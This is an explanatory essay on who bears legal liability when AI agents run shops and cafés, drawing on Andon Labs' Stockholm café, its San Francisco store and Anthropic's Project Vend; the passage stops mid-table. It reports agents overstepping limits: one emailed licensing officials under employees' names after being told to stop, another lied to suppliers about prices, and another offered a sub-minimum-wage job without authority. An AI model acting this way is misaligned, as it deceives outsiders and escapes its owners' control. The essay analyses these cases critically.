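# Who answers for losses when an AI agent runs a business

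## The parties, the kinds of loss and the legal terms

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal, taking actions such as ordering goods or paying bills with little step-by-step instruction. In 2025 and 2026 companies put such agents in charge of vending machines, shops and a café, where the agents bought stock, opened accounts with suppliers and recruited staff. Some of their decisions lost money, and some exceeded the agent's role. Lawyers mostly handle these losses under contract law, tort law (the law of civil wrongs), product liability and company law, all of which are older than the technology. Under those rules a person or a company always bears the loss, because an AI agent cannot owe or pay anything.

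Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 and had an agent nicknamed Mona manage it. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. According to a company post that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted, the agent responded by ordering 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The order raises the questions of who delegated the ordering, who should have prevented the mistake and who pays for the tomatoes. The answer to all three is usually the business itself when a human manages it, but the answers can be three different companies when an AI agent does.

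### Developer, operator and owner

The developer trains the AI model. The operator turns that model into a working agent by writing its instructions and connecting it to email, payments and supplier accounts, and then keeps it running. The owner is the person or company whose business, money and licences the agent uses.

One company can hold two of these roles, as Andon Labs does in Stockholm. The agent runs on Google's Gemini model, according to Brooks (2026) in the Associated Press report *The barista is human*, which makes Google the developer. Andon Labs is the operator because it set up the agent and told it to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the operational details and ask for new tools if it needed them. It is also the owner, because the café carries its name and, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, it formally employed every worker.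 So Andon Labs chose to delegate the tomato order, could have put a limit on orders, and paid for the tomatoes.

Suppose a family bakery rents a ready-made purchasing agent from a software company, which built it on another firm's model. The bakery chose to delegate, but it cannot see or change most of the agent's instructions. The software company can change them, but it may not know that the bakery has no cold store. The model's developer knows most about the model's weaknesses but perhaps nothing about bakeries. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, noted that the firm providing an AI system knows how it was tested and what data went into it, but may never pass that on to the firm running it. The institute concluded that in such cases the provider should bear more of the liability. The bakery's knowledge of its own trade, however, is a reason for the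 bakery to bear more.

Real chains can have more than three links. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists seven steps, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished system. A different company may carry out each step, possibly in a different country, or one company may carry out several. "Developer", "operator" and "owner" are therefore names for jobs, and the outcome of a dispute depends on which company did which job.

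Many laws and articles use a fourth word, "deployer", for whoever puts an AI system to use. Andon Labs is clearly the deployer at the Stockholm café. In the bakery example, the deployer could be the bakery, which uses the agent in its trade, the software company, which runs the agent from day to day, or both.

Other texts divide the roles differently. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explains that the European Union's AI Act assigns duties to "providers", "deployers", importers and distributors, while a California statute, AB 316, covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes "providers" from "operators".

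These differences mostly follow from each text's purpose. The AI Act imposes duties in advance, so its drafters needed a separate name for whoever can carry out a duty at each stage. AB 316 bars one defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and a broad list of verbs does that better than a list of roles. A contract usually names its parties according to who sells and who buys. The software company in the bakery example might be a "provider" in a statute and a "supplier" in its contract, and neither label would settle whether it took reasonable care.

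### Own loss and outside loss

An own loss falls on the business itself. Examples are the spoiled tomatoes and the cost of running the agent. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that on many days the fees for the AI model matched or exceeded the café's takings. An outside loss falls on someone else, such as a customer, a worker or a supplier. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, gave Brooks an example when he asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning.

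*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) makes much the same distinction in tort law between victims who deployed the AI themselves and victims who did not. A driver who switches on a self-driving system has chosen to rely on it, while a patient whose hospital uses AI without telling anyone has made no such choice and has no control over it. The café's owner is like the driver. Its customers are more like the patient, although if the café is advertised as AI-run, they know a little more than the patient does.

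A separate distinction is between physical harm and pure economic loss. Food poisoning is physical harm, and lawyers usually treat property damage the same way. Pure economic loss is money lost without injury or property damage. Brooks reported that in an earlier Andon Labs pilot with a vending machine business, the agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to gain leverage. A supplier that cut its own price in response would suffer pure economic loss.

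What happens to a loss depends mostly on whether it is an own loss or an outside loss. An own loss stays with the owner unless the owner can pass it to somebody else, because nobody can sue themselves. An outside loss first falls on a person who may never have agreed to deal with an AI agent. That person can look for somebody to claim from, and whoever pays may then try to recover the money from another company in the chain.

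The kind of harm determines which claims are realistic. English and American courts allow negligence claims for injury and damaged property fairly readily. They are much more reluctant to allow them for pure economic loss, partly because one mistake can cost an unlimited number of people money. A claimant generally needs a special reason, such as the defendant having taken on responsibility for the claimant's finances. The poisoned customer therefore has more routes to compensation than the misled supplier, who would need to rely on a contract or the rules about false statements.

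An owner who wants to pass a loss to its operator is often in the weaker position too. There was nothing wrong with the canned tomatoes, so the owner would be complaining that it spent money on something it could not use. That is pure economic loss, so its contract with the operator would matter far more than negligence law. Herbosch observes that writing about AI liability has concentrated on physical harm, although such cases make up only a small fraction of AI applications. Orders for things they cannot use suggest that shops and cafés follow that pattern. If they do, the claims that are easiest to bring cover the less common losses.

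### Contract, tort and authority

The terms below come from English and American law, where much of the debate has taken place. Many disputes over the Stockholm café would fall under Swedish law, which differs in detail.

A contract creates obligations that the parties agree to. If a café orders 100 loaves and the wholesaler delivers them, the café owes the price even if it can sell only ten. The wholesaler does not have to show that anyone was careless. A contract generally binds only the parties to it, so a contract between an owner and an operator cannot take away a customer's rights.

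Tort law imposes duties on people whether or not they agreed to them. The most general tort is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. According to the Law Commission, causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable.

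The Law Commission tests these rules on an imaginary household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, after extensive testing in which it never hurt anyone. The claimant only has to show that a machine moving around a home could foreseeably hurt a child somehow, even if the chance was very small. The exact mechanism need not be foreseeable, which weakens any argument by the makers that nobody could have foreseen the accident. But the makers may still escape liability if they took every reasonable precaution, because then they did not breach their duty. Similarly, it is easy to foresee that an AI agent running a café will sometimes order the wrong thing, but much harder to say how many checks a reasonable owner would have made.

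Strict liability removes that second question, since the defendant pays whether or not it took reasonable care. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) gives two American examples: sellers of defective products, and people who carry on unusual activities that are highly dangerous even when done carefully. Ordering bread is not such an activity. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is a panel that issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted its July 2026 statement on AI, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the statement confines strict liability in English law to certain product cases.

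Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, pay for a wrong that another party commits. If a barista carelessly scalds a customer at work, the café owner pays even if the barista was well trained. Lawyers disagree about whether courts can apply this rule to an AI manager. SCL reports the UKJT's view that an AI system owes no duties, so it commits no wrong for which anyone else could be vicariously liable. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) point out in *New tech, old law* that an employer can still be liable when a human employee uses an AI tool carelessly. *Insuring emerging risks* considers it plausible that American courts could extend the employer's rule to AI agents. On the UKJT's view, an injured customer normally has to show that some person or company was careless. If courts extended the employer's rule, the customer would instead have to show that the agent's conduct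 was wrongful, by whatever standard courts chose for software.

Authority is the power to bind somebody else to a contract. Actual authority is the power the business gave the agent. It can be express, as in a written instruction to buy bread, or implied, as when an instruction to run a café includes the power to buy what the café needs. Apparent authority is the power an outsider may reasonably believe the agent has because of how the business has behaved. Suppose an owner spends months paying for its agent's orders of more than $500, then privately limits the agent to $500 an order. An order for $2,000 exceeds the agent's actual authority, but a wholesaler who doesn't know about the limit could argue that the agent had apparent authority. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects American courts to apply both ideas to AI agents, along with ratification, which may bind a business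 to an unauthorised deal if it knowingly accepts the benefit.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists and lawyers use the word "agent" for different things. In computing, it describes what a system can do. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes the Singapore government's framework for agentic AI, which says there is no consensus on a definition. The framework lists common features of such systems, which plan and act with some independence over several steps to reach a goal set by a user.

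In law, an agent is a person with the power to create legal relations between another person, the principal, and outsiders. A shop's human buyer is an agent, and a company can be one too. The standard American definition, which Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz cites, requires the principal to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control, and requires the agent to consent. Software can plan and place an order, but it is hard to see how it can consent in the legal sense. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) add in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the technical definition of an AI agent does not require it to have any legal authority. This distinction between technical and legal agents is orthodox, though they have a reason to stress it because they are promoting their own registration scheme for AI agents.

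*Mobley v. Workday*, an American case about software that screens job applicants, shows how easy it is to confuse the two meanings of "agent". The court let a claim proceed on the theory that Workday, the vendor, had acted as an agent of the employers who used its tools. The agent in that theory is Workday, a company that can defend itself in court and pay damages, rather than its software.

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and owe obligations in one's own name. Humans and companies have it, so a company can own property, sign contracts and go bankrupt. The Law Commission states that AI systems currently lack it, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. An AI agent may control a bank account, but the money in it belongs to whichever person or company the law recognises as the owner. Some scholars propose giving AI systems a form of legal personality, with their own assets to pay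 claims against them.

When an AI agent replaces a human buyer, an injured party has one fewer person to sue. A human buyer who exceeds their authority can lose the job, and an outsider who relied on the buyer's claim to have authority can often sue the buyer personally. With an AI agent, the outsider has to bring that claim against the owner, the operator or the developer, or it fails. The Law Commission uses the term "liability gap" for a case in which no person is liable for what an AI system did. It does not assume that every such gap needs closing, since people already cause one another plenty of harm for which nobody is liable. When nobody is liable, the loss stays with whoever suffered it.

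## What has gone wrong in shops and cafés run by AI agents

The best-documented businesses run by AI agents are a group of office vending machines, a gift shop in San Francisco and the Stockholm café. The evidence is narrow because Andon Labs helped to run all of them. The company chose most of the tools and instructions, and much of what outsiders know comes from its own posts or interviews with its staff. It also deliberately looks for failures. An ordinary business might see the same errors more or less often.

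### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* prints part of the instructions, which told the agent that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on the messaging service Slack. Its emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling it.

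The shop lost money. Its customers were mostly Anthropic employees, and they talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and even free goods. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube (a small, very heavy block of metal), Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also turned down easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was on the staff, Claudius announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

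For a time Claudius told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up, an error that could have shifted a loss to them. Anyone who followed that instruction would have paid a stranger or nobody, and the shop would still not have received the money. At the end of March Claudius also invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not work out what had triggered this behavior.

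Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

For a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December post under the same title, describes a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now send payment links to collect a customer's money before ordering anything. It still could not pay for goods itself, so it had to go to a human before each purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

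Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before making an offer. As a result, its prices rose and its delivery estimates became more realistic. A second agent, "Seymour Cash", which Anthropic appointed as chief executive to supervise Claudius, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds, each of which cost the shop the whole price of a sale. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

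Both agents were willing to make an illegal contract. An employee asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The employee would buy the onions on the market in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price. If onions had risen to $0.85, the shop would have owed the employee $80. The Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts, and the agents dropped the plan after another employee told them so. The requirement to see a human before each purchase might not have prevented the contract, since neither side would have owed any money until January.

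The return to profit also calls for caution, because Anthropic does not say whether its figures include the cost of running the models or the wages of the people who stocked the fridges. The company writes that the agents still needed a great deal of human support. In the shop and café that came next, model fees could use up everything customers paid.

### The budgets and results of the shop and the café

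Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, a wealthy part of San Francisco, and Andon Market opened there in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company gave an agent called Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to set up a shop there and run it at a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes a company post saying that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space. An owner who gives such broad instructions would struggle to argue that the agent exceeded them by ordering candles.

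Schäfer's article *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, which draws on reporting by the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports the shop's finances after about four months. Just under $62,000 of the budget remained in September. The shop had sold 800 products for about $25,000, but Anthropic's charges for computing came to about $26,000, so it would have lost money even without paying for rent, labour or stock.

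The real loss may be larger than the fall in the budget, because Andon Labs may have paid some costs separately. If the store's takings were added back to the budget, Luna spent about $63,000 in total. That seems too little to cover four months of rent, stock and AI fees in San Francisco, plus pay for the two full-time workers mentioned in Fortune (2026). According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted in April that it would make a profit within three months, but the founders told the station that this was unlikely.

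Luna's wide powers left its human staff with little authority to act. The Next Web recounts a visit in June by John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at the Beth Israel Deaconess medical centre. Customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could not sell the visitors mugs, as an assistant in a normal shop would have, because nobody had authorised the employee to take cash or a card. They then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, whose payment links failed, and the mugs they had ordered arrived broken.

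The café in Stockholm started with less money, a little over $21,000. Mona drew up a list of tasks from the lease, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and internet contracts, and applied for the permits. PYMNTS reported that the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in the first two weeks. More than a quarter of that may have come from two unusual deals. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffee vouchers to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The vouchers left the café owing 300 coffees, for which it had been paid just over $3 each.

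By 11 May, according to Brooks, sales had passed $5,700 but less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs, which made the café's finances look worse than its daily trade alone would have. The lease required a deposit of $13,000. If that came out of the same budget, it would explain more than half of the spending, and a deposit can be refunded.

That excuse was less convincing by November. Tuutti reported that the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, which left very little income to cover Mona's running costs. The early interest in a café with an AI manager had apparently not brought in regular customers.

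### Bad judgment

In many cases the agent had the facts it needed, or could have asked for them, and still made a poor decision. In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered canned tomatoes, which would keep, but nothing on the menu used them.

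At a Stockholm café run by an AI agent, the baristas put the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's list, which includes 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk. The Tico Times adds ten litres of olive oil. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista, told the paper that the café had no use for them.

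Luna also made poor choices at its store in San Francisco. Two weeks after the opening, reporters found an odd mixture of goods and far too many candles, the subject of Bloomberg's headline *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game and four copies of a book about mushrooms. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It priced one book at $48 although a label underneath gave the normal price as $25. At first it told staff not to use price tags, so that customers would have to phone it to ask for prices, but the staff ignored this and labelled the goods.

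Andon Labs bore nearly all of these losses, since it had provided the money. The napkin and candle wholesalers gained sales. The staff bore a smaller burden, the work of explaining, storing and correcting, which does not appear in any accounts. They also sometimes saved the business money, such as when they put prices on the shelves.

At least one poor decision made extra work for officials. Mona applied to the police for permission to put tables outside and attached a sketch it had generated of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona later obtained the permit. According to the company post that Willison quotes, this police website did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use for official business. If it had, Mona would have had to involve a human, who might have looked at the sketch first.

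### Lost memory

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window. An agent that runs for months therefore has to keep older information in notes and look it up when needed. If it fails to look something up, it acts without that information.

Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, told Brooks that the limits of Mona's context window probably explained its ordering problems. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer see that it placed it. On some days the café had far too much bread. On others Mona missed the bakeries' deadline, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees. Forgetting earlier orders could explain this, but so could poor planning.

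Andon Labs paid for the surplus bread and the extra deliveries, and lost the sandwich sales. Other people lost time. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. A barista came in on a day off to receive one that arrived at 5 a.m. Mona also often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which Brooks describes as unacceptable in Swedish workplaces. When it noticed a mistake in an order, it tended to send the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it, and someone there had to read them and work out which version was right.

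Similarly, the day after Andon Market opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

The most serious case of lost memory involved a worker's job. Luna had written an employee handbook that required a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and said repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reported that Luna kept forgiving the lateness because it had lost track of the handbook. The Next Web adds that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months but took no step under the contract.

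Andon Labs then intervened by asking Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its own rules and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. That overstates Luna's part, because the company raised the subject with a question that hinted at the answer. It later replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same decision, while weaker ones were more hesitant. The experiment is better evidence of how models respond when asked to consider a dismissal than of whether they would start one. It is also unclear which model Luna was using, since The Star names Claude Opus 4.8 and The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6.

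Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. If so, the delay cost Andon Labs some wages for hours the employee did not work, and it may have left colleagues to cover the shifts. The employee kept the job longer but had to deal with a manager that applied its own rules unpredictably. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, links the dismissal to the shop's financial losses. Its text is AI-generated, and the press reports do not support that link. The shop was losing money because it sold too little and paid too much for computing.

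Andon Labs, as the employer, would have to defend the dismissal under employment law. It had more control over the decision than the headlines suggested. Lukas Petersson said the company would have stepped in if Luna had made an illegal or unethical decision. An employer that automatically accepted its agent's recommendations would bear the same legal responsibility without having checked them.

### Overstepping

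An agent oversteps when it acts outside its role or does something it was told not to do. The clearest example is the café's application for an alcohol licence, for which Mona wrote to the licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee. It said it did this because officials would answer a human more quickly. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same thing again under another employee's name.

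Mona had a legitimate aim, which was to get the café a licence and a prompt reply. But it had no permission to use other people's names, and after the correction it had been told not to. The second email may have been another memory failure, if Mona no longer had access to the correction, or Mona may have applied the correction only to the first colleague. The cause matters to whoever has to repair the agent, but it matters less to the officials and the two employees, who could not have prevented the emails. The officials twice dealt with someone other than the person named in the email, and the employees' names were on emails they had not written.

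Claudius overstepped in a different way during the second phase of Project Vend, when it tried to hire a security officer. An employee had reported that people were taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked that employee to take the job and began to negotiate a wage of $10 an hour, well below California's minimum. When another employee told Claudius that it had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the chief executive would have had to approve the job anyway. Nobody lost anything because everyone involved knew the shop was an experiment, but a stranger might have taken the offer seriously and turned up for work.

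The limits of a role also depend on who can change them, and Claudius was easily misled about that. While Anthropic was choosing a name for the chief executive agent, one employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for the same name. Claudius then confused the vote on a name with an election and announced that a member of staff called Mihir was the new chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control. In a real business, someone who wanted cheap goods could try to mislead an agent in the same way.

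Overstepping has cost far less money in these cases than bad purchasing has. It worries people more because it often affects outsiders and a business can't limit it with a budget. A cap on Mona's spending would have reduced the pile of napkins but wouldn't have stopped the emails.

### Luna's claim to own the outcomes

About two weeks after Andon Market opened, a post titled *On Running a Real Business* appeared under Luna's name in reply to sceptical comments on a technology forum. The post said the question that mattered was whether Luna owned the outcomes, and answered that it did: "If this store fails, it's my failure, not a team of engineers pulling levers". PYMNTS used the same language when it wrote that Mona "owned financial outcomes from day one".

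In law, neither agent owns anything. Andon Labs signed the lease, provided the $100,000 and formally employs the staff. If the shop closes after a year, the landlord can claim the remaining rent from Andon Labs, subject to the terms of the lease, but not from Luna. A human manager who wrote the same sentence would at least risk a salary and a reputation. Luna has no salary or reputation that a creditor could use, and Andon Labs can replace the model or rewrite its instructions at any time.

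The post is more useful as a description of what Andon Labs allowed Luna to do. According to the post, Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made deals to sell local artists' work on consignment and changed staff schedules, all without prior human approval. It turned to "the Board" when a tool broke, when it lacked some ability or when it was unsure about strategy. If that account is accurate, Andon Labs deliberately let Luna make ordinary commercial decisions alone. But a language model's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and the later dismissal went ahead only after people at the company had prompted and approved it.

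Andon Labs does not try to hand responsibility to its agents. In its launch post for the shop, quoted by Fortune, the company promised the workers guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protection. It also wrote that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now." These promises make the experiment safer for the staff, but they also make it a poor guide to what would happen under an owner who had little money or wanted to save on wages.

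### People who never agreed to take part

Willison found the café's stories amusing until they involved people outside it. He called it unethical for the experiment to take time from suppliers and the police, who had not chosen to join it. He thought the café's emails and sketch were much worse than the unwanted email of thanks that agents in an earlier project, AI Village, had sent to the programmer Rob Pike. He proposed that a human should check any outgoing action that affects other people.

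The people involved agreed to take part to very different degrees. Anthropic's employees knew that they were dealing with Claudius and enjoyed trying to trick it. Customers who visit a café because an AI runs it have accepted some inconvenience. The baristas in Stockholm work for Andon Labs and are paid for their trouble. Luna did not tell some job applicants in San Francisco that it was an AI unless they asked, so those who didn't know could not have agreed to an experiment. Luna said that disclosing this in the advertisement would "confuse candidates" and deter good ones.

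Suppliers earn money from the café and may regard confused customers as a normal part of business, but the police and the licensing officials earn nothing from it. The harm to each of them was small, perhaps a few minutes, and people who open cafés also send in poor drawings. Willison's complaint would become much stronger if thousands of businesses used agents like Mona, since each owner could skip the checking and leave officials to do it for all of them.

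Andon Labs gives several reasons for running the experiments in public. Hanna Petersson told Brooks that AI would be a large part of society and that the company wanted to see which ethical questions arise when AI employs people and runs a business. Axel Backlund, the other co-founder, said in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) that the aim was to learn how models behave in situations that will become common. In a post reported by PYMNTS, the company said it also wanted to find failures before agents operate without oversight.

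These are good reasons to run tests, and publishing the failures has made the tests useful to others. The company also has a commercial interest. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that its main business is testing models for leading AI developers before release, so running real shops helps it sell its expertise. But none of these reasons justifies taking up a supplier's or a police officer's time without asking them.

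Andon Labs and Willison disagree more deeply about human checks. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, describes the company's goal as organisations "without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that human checks provide "a mirage". This position has some merit. A person who approves hundreds of routine messages may stop reading them, and a company that expects others to remove the checks has a reason to find out what happens without them. But Willison asks for a check only on actions that affect outsiders. A person who read Mona's letter to the licensing department could have seen the false name at once.

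Such a check would make the experiment less realistic, since Andon Labs would see what Mona tried to send but not how a real official reacted. It would still record the attempt to impersonate an employee, which is the failure the company says it is looking for. The first phase of Project Vend worked similarly. Claudius treated its email contacts as wholesalers, but every message went to Andon Labs.

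## When the agent's orders and promises bind the business

Claudius's early emails could not put anyone in debt, but Mona and Luna wrote to real suppliers, who sent goods and expected payment. Whether the business owes the money depends on whether the messages formed a contract, whose contract it was, and whether the business can legally get out of it. The law is fairly settled for routine orders, which the business has to pay for, but much less settled when an agent does something its owner had forbidden.

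### How an order becomes a contract

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. If Mona fills in a wholesaler's form for 6,000 napkins, the order is usually the offer, and the wholesaler accepts by confirming it or sending the goods. The café can normally withdraw the order until then, so one of Mona's emails headed "EMERGENCY" could cancel it if the email arrived before the wholesaler accepted. After that, the café would need the wholesaler's agreement to cancel.

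English and American courts judge both steps by what a reasonable person on the other side would understand. An order for 6,000 napkins looks like a wish to buy them, even if no human at the café wanted that many.

American lawmakers removed most of the remaining doubt about machine-made contracts long before AI agents existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. Its official comments describe a carmaker whose computer sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and starts the shipment. Section 14 allows the two machines to form a contract even if no individual knew about it. California's version, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, has the same rule, so the owner of Andon Market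 could not refuse to pay for candles just because no human had seen the order.

Not every automated message forms a contract under UETA, however. The act applies only where both sides have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their behaviour. It leaves the terms of the deal to ordinary contract law.

### Whose contract it is

Andon Labs is clearly the buyer at the Stockholm café. The buyer is harder to identify when the bakery's rented agent orders a tonne of flour, because the order comes from the software company's servers.

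The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024, covers how to attribute an automated system's actions. It is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute the system's actions. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the official guide, UNCITRAL (2025), this means the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited and how the parties had dealt with each other before.

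The software company's control of the settings is a reason to treat it as the buyer. The delivery address, the benefit and any earlier purchases from the same mill are reasons to treat the bakery as the buyer, and it normally would be. It would not matter that nobody at the bakery knew about this order. The model law does not deal with the relationship between the bakery and the software company, so the bakery could still bring any claim it had against the company.

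The test also helps with Mona's habit of writing in other people's names. If Mona had signed a supply contract in an Andon Labs employee's name, that employee would not have become the buyer, because the company, not the employee, was using Mona to buy supplies.

### Treating the agent as a tool

The simplest reason for holding the owner to the contract is that the agent is the owner's tool. UETA's comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and state that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. UNCITRAL likewise describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Article 7 of its model law provides that an unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent an action from being attributed to the user.

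The American statutes are less definite than the commentary on them. UETA's introductory note states that a machine's actions bind its user, but section 14 provides only that a contract "may be formed" by electronic agents. The note also leaves it to other law to determine whether a particular record is attributable to a particular person. The federal E-SIGN Act protects a contract made by an electronic agent so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", as published by Justia. The Act does not specify when an action is attributable, so a supplier who relies on it needs another rule that makes the agent's act the owner's.

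UETA's drafters were also thinking mainly of programs that stay within preset instructions. They did foresee machines that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies two difficulties with applying the statute to such machines. The first is that the comments derive the intention to make a contract from the machine's "programming and use", but one company may program an AI agent and another may use it, and their aims may conflict. For example, a developer could build an agent to favour shops that have a deal with the developer, while the user wants the best price.

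That would be a real grievance, but the shop that receives the order may know nothing about it. The grievance is a better reason to let the user claim against the developer than to leave an innocent shop unpaid.

The other difficulty Proskauer raises is that a tool has no will of its own, and AI agents may one day have one. This probably would not release the owner, because an agent with a will would resemble an employee, and employees routinely bind their employers to contracts.

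### Borrowing the rules on authority

Lawyers who compare the agent to an employee use the rules on actual and apparent authority instead. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz suggests that an AI agent's express authority could come from its settings and permission switches, and its implied authority from an owner repeatedly letting it do a kind of task without stepping in.

Agency law treats software as a tool rather than an agent. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A court that applied the rules on authority to an AI agent would therefore be borrowing them by analogy. It might do so because those rules deal with limits on an agent's role. The law of tools offers little help with such limits, since ordinary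 tools are not told which contracts they may sign.

Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority to act. For example, an owner might connect an agent to the company's signing software so that it can sign delivery notes. The connection would also let the agent sign a lease, but would not show that the owner had agreed to leases. A landlord who received the lease from the company's own signing account might still reasonably think the owner had agreed.

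### A long contract the agent was told not to sign

The two approaches usually lead to the same result for an order of napkins. They can differ for a large commitment, such as the electricity contract Mona arranged for the café. Suppose a café owner tells an agent never to sign anything lasting more than a month, but the agent leases a coffee machine for three years at $600 a month, a total of $21,600. When the owner finds out and objects, the leasing company demands payment.

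If the agent is a tool, the café is bound by default. The one-month limit was a private setting on the café's own equipment, and the leasing company could not see it.

If the rules on authority apply, the agent had no actual authority, because the owner had forbidden the deal. The leasing company then has to prove apparent authority, based on something the owner did. It might succeed if the owner had introduced the agent to suppliers as the manager in charge of equipping the café. The agent's own claim to have permission would not be enough, since a human buyer cannot create authority by asserting it either.

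A court that mixed the approaches could undo that safeguard. Under the tool approach, an email in which the agent writes "I am authorised to sign" counts as the owner's statement. If the court then used that statement as evidence of apparent authority, the agent could give itself any power by claiming to have it. The court needs to apply the same approach to both the email and the lease.

The table compares the likely results. The third column adds Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law, an optional rule that sometimes stops the other party from relying on an unexpected action.

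| Situation | Agent as a tool | Agent as a tool, with Article 8 | Rules on authority |
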